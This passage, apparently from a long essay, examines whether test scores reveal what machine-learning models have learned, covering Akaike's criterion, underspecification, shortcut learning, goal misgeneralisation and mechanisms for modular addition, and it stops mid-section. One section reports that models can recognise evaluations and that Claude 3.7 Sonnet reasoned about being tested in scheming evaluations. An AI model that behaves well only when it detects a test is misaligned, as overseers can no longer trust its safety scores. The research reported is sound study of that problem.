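The balance between fit and simplicity has a formula. In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought into philosophy a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike had published in 1973. In their terminology, a model M is a whole family of curves, such as all straight lines, with k adjustable parameters. L(M) is the member of the family that fits the data best. The model's score is

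log Pr(data | L(M)) − k

The first term measures fit, and the second subtracts one point for each adjustable parameter. Suppose some measurements have a log probability of −40 under the best straight line and −38 under the best fifth-degree polynomial. The line has two parameters and the polynomial six, so their scores are −42 and −44. The line scores higher even though the polynomial fits better.

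Under certain assumptions, the score is an unbiased estimate of the model's predictive accuracy, which is the log probability that the fitted curve would give, on average, to a new dataset of the same size from the same source. When the loss is the negative log probability, predictive accuracy is the generalisation error times the number of cases, with the sign reversed. Akaike's criterion thus estimates the same quantity as a test set, without setting any data aside. It does not estimate the probability that the model is true. Even if the true law were a fifth-degree polynomial, the line could still score higher when the polynomial's extra terms were small and there was little data.

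Akaike's criterion does not work for large networks. The small Inception network had 1.65 million weights and 50,000 training pictures. A log probability cannot exceed zero, so after subtracting the number of weights, the network's score is at most −1.65 million. Guessing at random among ten classes has no parameters and scores 50,000 × ln(1/10), or about −115,000. The criterion therefore ranks guessing above a network that got most of the test pictures right. Akaike's derivation assumes far more data than parameters, and the number of weights is evidently a poor measure of how much a network overfits. *What is overfitting* (2021) observes that good prediction after a perfect fit to noisy data is puzzling only to those who expect simpler models to generalise better.

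### When the true model predicts worse

The polynomial example is not an oddity of Akaike's formula. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguishes explanatory modelling, which tests causal theories, from predictive modelling, which forecasts new observations. She argues that many fields confuse the two. For squared error, the expected error of a fitted model f̂ on a new case has three parts:

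expected error = Var(Y) + bias² + Var(f̂)

Var(Y) is the noise, which no model can predict. Bias is the error from choosing the wrong form of model, and Var(f̂) comes from estimating the model's parameters from a limited sample. The aim in explanatory modelling is to find the correct form, so researchers try to minimise bias. In predictive modelling they minimise the sum of bias² and Var(f̂), and may therefore choose a wrong model that is easier to estimate.

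A false model can predict better than the true one. Suppose an outcome depends on two uncorrelated predictors, x₁ and x₂, each with a variance of 1, plus noise with a variance of 1. The effect of x₂ is 0.1, and there are 50 observations. Leaving x₂ out adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected squared error. Including it means estimating its effect from 50 noisy observations, which adds about 1/50 = 0.02. On average, the false model without x₂ therefore has a lower squared error than the true model, by about 0.01.

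With more than about 100 observations, the true model predicts better. If the two predictors have a correlation of 0.9, however, x₁ already carries most of the information in x₂, so leaving x₂ out adds only (1 − 0.81) × 0.01 = 0.0019 to the expected squared prediction error. The true model then needs about 530 observations to predict as well as the model without x₂. With fewer observations, the model without x₂ predicts better, even though it omits a real cause and overstates the effect of x₁ by about 0.09.

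Shmueli gives the example of the Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest to predict how users would rate films. A leading team found that adding information about actors and directors did not improve its best models. The team thought these attributes explained some of the users' behaviour, but past ratings apparently already contained whatever was useful for prediction. Blending the predictions of several models helped more, and the winning entry predicted ratings well while explaining little about why people like films.

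More data removes the estimation problem, and language models train on vast amounts of text, so for common patterns, estimating one more real effect must add very little error. The problem remains for a fact that appears in only a few dozen passages, much as it does for x₂. More data also doesn't help distinguish two models that predict equally well from the start.

*Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) defends the link between prediction and explanation for a class of regression models, provided the candidate models are causally consistent. To meet that condition, researchers must already know something about the causes. The paper also argues that a model that predicts badly is more likely to have missed or misrepresented something important about the process behind the data. This is plausible as a general tendency, so poor prediction is a useful warning, but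 a model that predicts well may still misrepresent that process.

### Prediction as compression

Sutskever's argument is specifically about text. People write about events, places and other people's intentions, so the next word often depends on facts outside the text. In a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, he gave the example of a detective novel whose last page gives the murderer's name. To predict the name, a model has to work out who did it. In another interview that year, he said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that gave rise to it.

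The theory of data compression makes this idea precise. Arithmetic coding can store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a hundred takes about 6.6. Apart from a small overhead, the compressed length of a text is therefore the model's total loss on it, measured in bits. Training a language model to predict better is the same as training it to compress better, and a compressor can save space only by exploiting regularities in the data. Supporters of the argument add that the regularities that save the most space come from whatever produced the text.

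Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested language models as compressors in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight DeepMind model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of ImageNet photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. These figures exclude the size of the model. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while each dataset was about one gigabyte, so the model and the compressed data together are much larger than the original data.

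A large enough model could compress its training data by storing much of it in its weights. Supporters can reasonably reply that a sender and a receiver could run the same training program from the same starting point, using the current network to encode each new token before training on it. The sender then doesn't have to transmit the weights, and the compressed length is the sum of the token losses at encoding. A short compressed length would show that the network had learned real regularities.

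Predictive success would not show which regularities a model had learned. Chinchilla's success with photographs and speech is a reason for caution, because a model trained mainly on text is unlikely to have learned much about how light falls on objects or how a throat produces sound. It more likely used general ways of continuing a sequence, such as picking up repetition and gradual change.

Even for text, the average loss may barely reflect whether a model can identify the murderer, as in Sutskever's example. If a novel has ten equally likely suspects, identifying the murderer lowers the loss on the name by ln 10, or about 2.3, compared with guessing equally among them. Over a novel of 100,000 tokens, this lowers the average by 0.000023, so a model could have an excellent average loss without ever identifying a murderer. Many such inferences together could lower the average noticeably, and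 researchers can measure the loss on those tokens separately, which would be better evidence than the average. Sutskever's claim is more secure for a perfect predictor, for which a later section gives formal results, than for a model whose loss is merely low.

### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation between linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and something outside language, including what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation, because its training data includes nothing outside language.

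In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders, A, in place of the other. It does well at small talk. When A describes a catapult she has built from coconuts, the octopus can send back suitable praise, and A supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it cannot give useful advice.

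Current language models give sensible answers to questions about bears. Bender and Koller's thought experiment was therefore too pessimistic about what a system can learn from text, at least when the text is most of the internet rather than the messages of two people. Unlike the octopus, a language model has been trained on many descriptions of bear attacks. Its good advice does not refute their main claim, however, because that claim is about meaning. On their definition, a system could give excellent advice about bears and still have learned only form.

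Othello-GPT is a harder case for Bender and Koller, because it learned to encode the board from tile names alone, which are form in the strictest sense. Patterns in form can therefore carry the structure of a domain. Bender and Koller could reply that nothing connects that structure to Othello, since the network would have learned the same thing from any other activity with the same pattern of moves. Structural realists similarly concede that one can know how things are related without knowing what they are. The network can have a world model, in the sense that it encodes states, without grasping what the tile names refer to. The disagreement with Sutskever is partly over whether "understanding" requires this grasp, and better prediction scores will not settle that question.

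### The link to the target

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher of science Emily Sullivan asks when a machine-learning model can help people understand the phenomenon it predicts. She argues that the main obstacle is usually a lack of evidence connecting the model to that phenomenon, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than the model being a black box.

She compares two image classifiers. One detects skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the classifier can add to an existing explanation even if nobody can follow its calculations. The other predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its developers linked its success to a theory about hormones before birth, but there is little independent support for that link, and the classifier might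 be using grooming or pose instead. A higher score would not decide between these explanations, because the classifier would do well under any of them. Deciding would take other evidence, such as tests on photographs in which grooming and pose do not vary with orientation.

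## Different functions with the same test score

A test score depends only on a model's outputs for inputs in the test distribution, so two models can have the same score and compute different functions. Suppose that at the Groningen market a mango is good exactly when it is soft, and half of the mangoes are soft. One grower supplies all the soft ones and puts a red sticker on each, and no other grower uses stickers. A model's only inputs are whether a mango is soft and whether it has a sticker. Four rules then classify every mango at this market correctly, in both training and testing. The last column gives their accuracy at another market, where half of the mangoes are soft, but every hard one has a sticker and no soft one does.

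| Buy the mango if it | Accuracy in Groningen | Soft, no sticker | Hard, sticker | Accuracy at the other market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is soft | 100% | buy (right) | leave (right) | 100% |
| has a sticker | 100% | leave (wrong) | buy (wrong) | 0% |
| is soft and has a sticker | 100% | leave (wrong) | leave (right) | 50% |
| is soft or has a sticker | 100% | buy (right) | buy (wrong) | 50% |

The rules differ only on two combinations that never occur in Groningen, so they get the same score on every Groningen test set. With k yes-or-no features there are 2ᵏ combinations. If m of them occur in the data, 2 to the power of (2ᵏ − m) functions agree on all the data. With ten features and 1,000 of the 1,024 combinations, that is 2²⁴, or almost 17 million functions.

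The two features do not have to agree perfectly. If one mango in 10,000 is soft but has lost its sticker, the generalisation errors of the first two rules differ by 0.01 percentage points. A test set of 10,000 mangoes has a 37% chance of containing no such mango, and if it contains one, the sticker rule still scores 99.99%. Which rule a model learns depends on the learning system's inductive bias, and often on accidents such as the random starting weights.

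### The Rashomon effect

Breiman's small network reached 32 different solutions with about equal test error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) notes that he also reported it for linear regression and decision trees. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) describes the resulting problem as not knowing which of the well-fitting models to interpret. Breiman suggested combining many good models into one, but many combinations may fit equally well too.

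*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) distinguishes two ways in which models with the same test score can differ. They can make the same predictions but differ in which features appear to matter, or they can make conflicting predictions about individual cases, which the paper calls predictive multiplicity. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of test cases can disagree on up to 10% of them. Ten such classifiers can produce conflicting predictions on half of all test cases if no two of them are wrong on the same case.

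*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared models of similar accuracy whose training runs differed in random elements, such as the order of the examples, and found that their predictions conflicted on up to about 50% of cases. Checking for such conflicts does not require many models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small but varied set of near-best models gave almost the same estimate of disagreement as a collection of roughly two million.

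### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similar held-out performance. This matters when the models behave differently outside the test distribution, because the procedure then has no means of selecting the one its users want.

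One of their examples is an epidemic. In a standard model, an infected person infects β others per day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, infections therefore grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D. That rate is 0.2 if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also 0.2 if β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both settings fit the first weeks equally well. The largest share of the population that is infected at any one time is

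1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / βD

which is 30% for the first setting and 4.5% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from this same model, so a wrong choice of model cannot explain the bad forecasts. The early data fix only the growth rate, and the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure happened to start.

They found the same pattern in large image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection. They stress-tested the copies on artificially damaged ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

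| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On pictures with some kinds of damage, the copies differed ten or twenty times as much as on the standard test. This effect was much smaller on ObjectNet. A copy's standard score was almost no help in predicting how well it would classify damaged pictures, as none of the correlations was clearly different from zero.

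The same thing happened with ten networks that detect eye disease from retinal photographs and differed only in their starting weights for fine-tuning. Their accuracy varied more on pictures from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was expected because there were only 287 such pictures, against 3,712 in the standard set, but chance alone would rarely produce this much (p = 0.007).

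D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from an older explanation for failures outside the test distribution, in which the misleading feature improves the test score. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect, and one classifier relied heavily on these marks. The marks partly reflect the doctor's judgement, so the classifier with the lowest generalisation error on such photographs has to use them. One would then expect every copy of a model to develop the same fault. When copies develop different faults, the training data must have allowed more than one solution, and a copy without a given fault may have been just as accurate.

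### One hundred copies of BERT

In a well-known experiment of this kind, described in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The copies began with the same pre-trained weights, and their training differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final classifier.

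All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples from MNLI, the dataset they trained on. On average, a pair of copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples, and all 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a dataset built to expose three rules of thumb that work well on MNLI. One of these, lexical overlap, is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. This rule correctly predicts that "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors", but wrongly predicts that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing gives 50% on HANS. The copies averaged 96% where the rule gave the right answer and 28% where it gave the wrong one, and in the latter cases individual copies ranged from 5% to 55%. On sentences that swapped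 subject and object, as in the doctor and lawyer example, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

Some failures did not depend on the seed. The best copy got only 4% right on passives such as "The senators were helped by the managers", which does not imply that the senators helped the managers. The cause must be something all the copies shared, in BERT or in the training data. But for subject-object swaps, quite different functions fit the training data and the standard test, and small random choices determined which one a copy learned. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the result also depended on the seed used to pre-train BERT. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the copies that handled lexical overlap well and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss, which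 are regions of weight settings with low loss.

### The horse and the watermark

BERT's rules of thumb are examples of what Robert Geirhos and colleagues described in 2020 as shortcut learning. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training and test data but is not the one the designers intended the model to use. Geirhos and colleagues observed that many models may generalise well to the test distribution, but only some solve the intended problem.

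Researchers often compare shortcuts to Clever Hans, a horse that became a scientific sensation around 1900 because he could supposedly count. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he was reading his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see a face. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the name to image classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Their most famous case comes from PASCAL VOC, a photograph collection used for years in a public competition. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a classifier that had good test results but recognised boats by the water, trains by the rails and horses by a copyright watermark. The organisers had gathered the pictures automatically from Flickr, where many of the horse photographs carried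 such a mark, and for years neither they nor the competitors noticed.

Held-out testing could not reveal the problem, because the test photographs carried the same watermarks as the training photographs. Researchers found it by computing how much each part of a picture contributed to the classifier's answer. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports a similar experiment with a neural network, VGG16, in which the watermark again contributed strongly to the answer "horse". This classifier was trained separately and learned the same shortcut, which suggests that the watermark helped classification on this dataset, as the ink marks did with skin lesions.

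### Newer and larger models

The experiments on ResNet-50, BERT and the watermark all date from 2020 or earlier, and their models are much smaller than current ones. Larger models trained on more varied data might have fewer such faults, since more of the features that misleadingly occur together will also appear separately in the training data.

For image models, more data helps more reliably than greater size. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models that match pictures to text, with between 63 million and 3.6 billion weights. In one of the tests, UrbanCars, a model has to classify a car as an urban or a country type. Each picture also has an urban or rural background and an urban or rural object, such as a traffic light or a cow, so there are eight combinations. A model's score is its accuracy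 on the worst of the eight, which is typically one where the surroundings suggest the wrong type of car.

The rank correlation between a model's size and its score was 0.68 on ImageNet but 0.05 on UrbanCars. The correlation between the amount of training data and the UrbanCars score was 0.41. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger one was usually better on ImageNet, but on UrbanCars it was worse about as often as it was better. Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, scored 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. The models in the full set differ in design and training data as well as size, so this gap is not due to chance alone, unlike the differences among the copies of BERT. It still shows that models with similar ImageNet scores can behave very differently on other data.

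*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that answer questions about pictures and found that even the best often relied on misleading cues.

Results for language models are more mixed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of copies trained with different seeds, using KL divergence, which is zero only when two probability distributions are equal. Copies of larger models first grew apart and then came back together later in training, while copies of smaller models never came back together. This is evidence that scale can reduce the number of different functions that training returns. However, the copies agreed less on rare words and on words that carry content, and a claim about the model's knowledge of the world would mostly depend on those words. van der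 Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 new language models of up to 410 million weights, with nine new seeds for each of five sizes, and still found some outlier runs.

HANS can still be hard for small models. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), a version of Google's Gemma 3 with one billion weights got 52.3% right, close to what guessing would score. This model was given a few worked examples in its prompt, whereas the copies of BERT were fine-tuned, so the two results are not directly comparable.

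*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) finds that language models learn to associate sentence patterns with subject areas and lose accuracy when a familiar pattern appears in a different area. It reports similar drops in GPT-4o and Llama 4, but calls these results speculative because outsiders cannot check whether those models were trained on the data in question. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that misleading associations in training text lead to confident, consistent errors that persist in larger models, which makes them hard to detect.

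The most direct evidence on the strongest recent models comes from *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which examined how eleven models arrived at answers to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of language models judged whether each solution derived its answer or used a shortcut, such as guessing a formula and checking that it fitted. The panel was calibrated against 300 solutions labelled by experts with PhDs. The share of correct answers reached by shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, a much older model. Shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems and 37.4% of solutions on the hardest benchmark. When answers are short and easy to check, a model that guesses and checks gets the same marks as one that derives its answers, but it will fail on problems whose answers are long or hard to check.

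The percentages are uncertain. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, but at those error rates the panel would overstate the share of shortcuts whenever the true share was below about 30%. Some classifications are also debatable. In one case, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product, and it searched near the sixth root of that number until it found them. The paper counts this as a shortcut, although the matching product proves the answer correct, because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes.

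Successive versions of GPT and Gemini used fewer shortcuts, but Claude Opus 4.8 used more than Opus 4.7. On this evidence, shortcut use is declining in most model families but has not disappeared.

### Goals that agree in training

Two goals can coincide in training just as two features can. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned exactly the same reward. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the hazards skilfully but often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps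 its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal.

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate can mislead. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests the trained agent may owe its small advantage to avoiding monsters and lava, since it ran straight past coins. The original study made a similar comparison and found that its agent missed the real coin somewhat less often than an agent would have missed an invisible one, so its agent may have been slightly drawn to the coin. The description "the agent wants to reach the end of the level" is itself a claim about the function, and it is only roughly true.

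### Models that can recognise a test

All the stress tests so far work by separating two features that had always occurred together. One feature, being a test, is very hard to separate from the rest because every test has it. Suppose one model behaves well everywhere and another behaves well only when the input looks like a test. If the second model recognises every test, the two get identical scores, however varied the tests are.

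This possibility depends on whether models can tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability in 12 models. They asked each model several questions about where transcripts came from, using 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

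The models' ratings depend partly on features that have little to do with testing. Every model in one experiment rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues partly correct for this.

Their benchmark measures whether models can recognise an evaluation when asked. It does not establish that models consider this unprompted or act on it, but they cite other work that bears on both. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. Several groups have also changed safety-relevant behaviour by altering the activations associated with this recognition. Such causal interventions are better evidence than a model's remarks, which may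 not reflect what determines its behaviour. For at least some models, then, a good score on a safety test may partly depend on recognising the test.

### What broader tests can exclude

The natural response to all these cases is to test more widely. In the mango example, a soft mango without a sticker rules out two of the four rules, and a hard mango with a sticker then leaves one. Each new combination halves the number of functions that fit. Testers can choose the combinations most likely to expose a fault, as in HANS, or disturb a model mid-task, for instance by adding detours to taxi routes.

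Broader training data works in the same way and sometimes needs surprisingly little variety. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level. The agent then pursued coins anywhere in the level, including the 80% where it had never seen one. An agent that pursued coins only in the rightmost 20% would have fitted the training data equally well, but training did not produce that agent. This result is the best argument against worrying about every function that fits the data, because it suggests that inductive bias makes most of them very unlikely. The contrived ones are probably among the least likely.

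The same kind of bias also produced the agent that ran past the coin and the copies of BERT that relied on overlapping words. Those functions are simple too, perhaps simpler than the intended ones. Wider testing is therefore most convincing when it covers the simple alternatives, but someone has to think of them first. Nobody designed a test for watermarks until the watermark was discovered. Removing shortcuts can also lower overall performance. Further training on artificial examples had this effect in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, although it helped models with misleading cues they had not met before.

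Hoeffding's inequality applies to a stress test, but only for the distribution its cases come from. D'Amour and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why no fixed set of stress tests will cover everything. They analysed a simplified network with random first-layer weights. Any two copies of it have practically the same generalisation error, but for each copy, a particular small shift in the inputs roughly triples its error and hardly affects the others. The direction of the shift depends on that copy's random weights, so a test that exposes a fault in one copy may miss the corresponding fault in another.

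*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) detects shortcuts by checking whether a model's answers stay the same under changes that should make no difference. If the answers change, the model is using a shortcut, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't show whether the model represents the shortcut explicitly in its reasoning. Even a behavioural test of every possible input would establish only which function the model computes, because two networks can give the same output for every input and still differ internally.

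## Different mechanisms for the same function

Long before anyone trained a language model, philosophers argued about the difference between what a system does and how it does it, because that difference bears on whether a machine that talks like a person must also think like one.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block considered the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. This view refines the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. It counts a system as intelligent if it can give such replies, however it does so.

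Block's counterexample is a machine that stores conversations. The number of conversations that two parties could type in an hour is huge but finite. Block imagines a team of programmers listing every one in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person, such as his Aunt Bertha, would say. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

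Block's machine, which answers from a stored list, would pass any one-hour test, yet he thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant but are no evidence of the man's own ability. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. He would still call Martians intelligent if they talked like us but had a very different psychology. He rules out only some mechanisms, including the stored list.

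One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour's conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences. A smaller version could store one reply to each possible series of remarks by the judge. With 50 remarks in an hour, it would still need about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ particles. Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence.

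That answer works against the definition, but trained networks are real machines with limited memory and training data. Chinchilla is too small to hold Block's list, just as the transformer that added 20-digit numbers was too small to hold a table of every sum. Chinchilla's training data could also have included only a tiny fraction of the possible conversations. If a model of that size replies sensibly to a wide sample of new conversations, it must be using the same weights to handle many different cases, so its good performance is some evidence about its mechanism.

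These limits rule out the complete list but leave many other mechanisms possible. Block suggests that a hybrid might do as well as most people in a Turing test. It would combine some stored conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program, which picked out key words such as "father" and returned stock questions about them. Block concedes that such tricks only postpone the point at which the memory becomes impossibly large. He also describes a computer that would use no stored conversations and would instead produce a person's replies by calculating the motion of every particle in the person's body.

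### Adding on a clock face

Researchers have found different mechanisms for the same task in trained networks. The best-studied task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number n (the modulus), and giving the remainder. People add hours this way with n = 12, so 8 + 7 = 3. There are only n² possible questions, or 3,481 when n is 59. A table of that many answers is physically possible, so the argument from memory limits doesn't rule it out here.

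Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that small transformers learned for this task. It turns addition into rotation about a circle. For 8 + 7 with a modulus of 12, the steps are as follows:

1. The network represents each number as a point on a circle, with 30° for each unit. The number 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (cos 240°, sin 240°) = (−0.50, −0.87), and 7 is at 210°, or (−0.87, −0.50).
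2. It combines the coordinates according to two identities from school trigonometry. The cosine of the total angle is cos 240° × cos 210° − sin 240° × sin 210° = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0. The sine is sin 240° × cos 210° + cos 240° × sin 210° = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The resulting point, (0, 1), is at 90°.
3. It gives each candidate answer c a score equal to the cosine of the angle between this point and c's own point. The answer 3 is at exactly 90° and scores 1, while 2 and 4 each score 0.87.

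With one circle, the right answer scores only 0.13 more than the best wrong answer, so the networks use several circles. On a circle of frequency 5, adding 1 is a turn of 150° instead of 30°, so 2 and 4 are far from 3. If the network adds the scores from frequencies 1 and 5, the right answer gets 2 and the best wrong answer gets 1. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that the transformers Nanda and colleagues examined used three to eight frequencies, and that experiments that removed parts of the network supported this account.

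These networks also showed grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but does badly on held-out ones until much later, when its test performance improves sharply. Nanda and colleagues found that the networks first memorised their examples, then gradually built the trigonometric mechanism, and finally removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, notes that the mechanism was already growing while test performance was still flat. A researcher looking only at the test score during that period would have missed most of the change inside the network.

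### The pizza algorithm

Other networks solve the same task without the trigonometric identities. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Zhong and colleagues, calls the algorithm above the "clock" and describes a second one, the "pizza". A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but then it averages the two points. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre of the circle, and each answer has its own line. These lines divide the disc into slices, so the rest of the network only has to identify the line.

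The two algorithms can be compared on three sums that all equal 3 modulo 12:

| Sum | Point computed by a clock | Point computed by a pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | (0, 1) | (0.68, 0.68) |
| 8 + 7 | (0, 1) | (−0.68, −0.68) |
| 11 + 4 | (0, 1) | (0.18, 0.18) |

Researchers can therefore distinguish a clock network from a pizza network by recording the activations just after the attention step. These depend only on the sum in a clock network, but also on how far apart the two numbers are in a pizza network. If the numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, as 11 and 4 are, their midpoint is close to the centre and the signal is weak. Other frequencies can compensate, because numbers nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another. A pizza network might still assign a lower probability to the right answer for such pairs, even if it always chose that answer.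 Its exact output probabilities would then be better evidence of its mechanism than its answers. The next section covers theorems on when such probabilities determine a model's representations.

Small changes in design can determine which algorithm a network learns. McCracken and colleagues used two transformers that differed only in their attention. One gave both numbers constant, equal attention, which suits averaging, and it learned the pizza algorithm. The other learned its own attention weights and the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues found both algorithms running in parallel in a single network.

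### A common scheme for clocks and pizzas

McCracken and colleagues accept that clocks and pizzas differ in the details of what they compute, but argue that both carry out the same abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to split one modular sum into several smaller ones. For example, since 12 = 3 × 4, one can work out 8 + 7 modulo 12 by adding the numbers separately modulo 3 and modulo 4. Modulo 3, the sum is 2 + 1 = 0. Modulo 4, it is 0 + 3 = 3. The answer is 3, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4.

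Each smaller sum narrows the answer down to a coset, a set of numbers with the same remainder. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors, so the exact method doesn't work, and McCracken and colleagues propose that networks approximate it. A neuron tuned to one frequency is active for an "approximate coset", a group of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and the right answer is the one that fits all the groups.

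This theory predicts that the number of randomly chosen frequencies a network needs to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones grows only with the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues trained clocks, pizzas and simpler feedforward networks on moduli of very different sizes, and the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically, except in feedforward networks with one hidden layer and no learned encoding of the inputs. Those networks used all of the roughly n/2 possible frequencies, though their neurons still followed the same wave patterns.

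The scheme shared by the clock and pizza algorithms is more specific than "this network adds correctly", because it rules out using a lookup table, counting upwards and carrying digits. But it leaves out the step where the two algorithms differ. Predicting which sums a network will answer with the least confidence still requires knowing which algorithm it uses.

### Two networks that draw one skull

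In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour, so a single image shows a network's output for every pixel. Researchers can display the activity of each internal neuron as an image in the same way.

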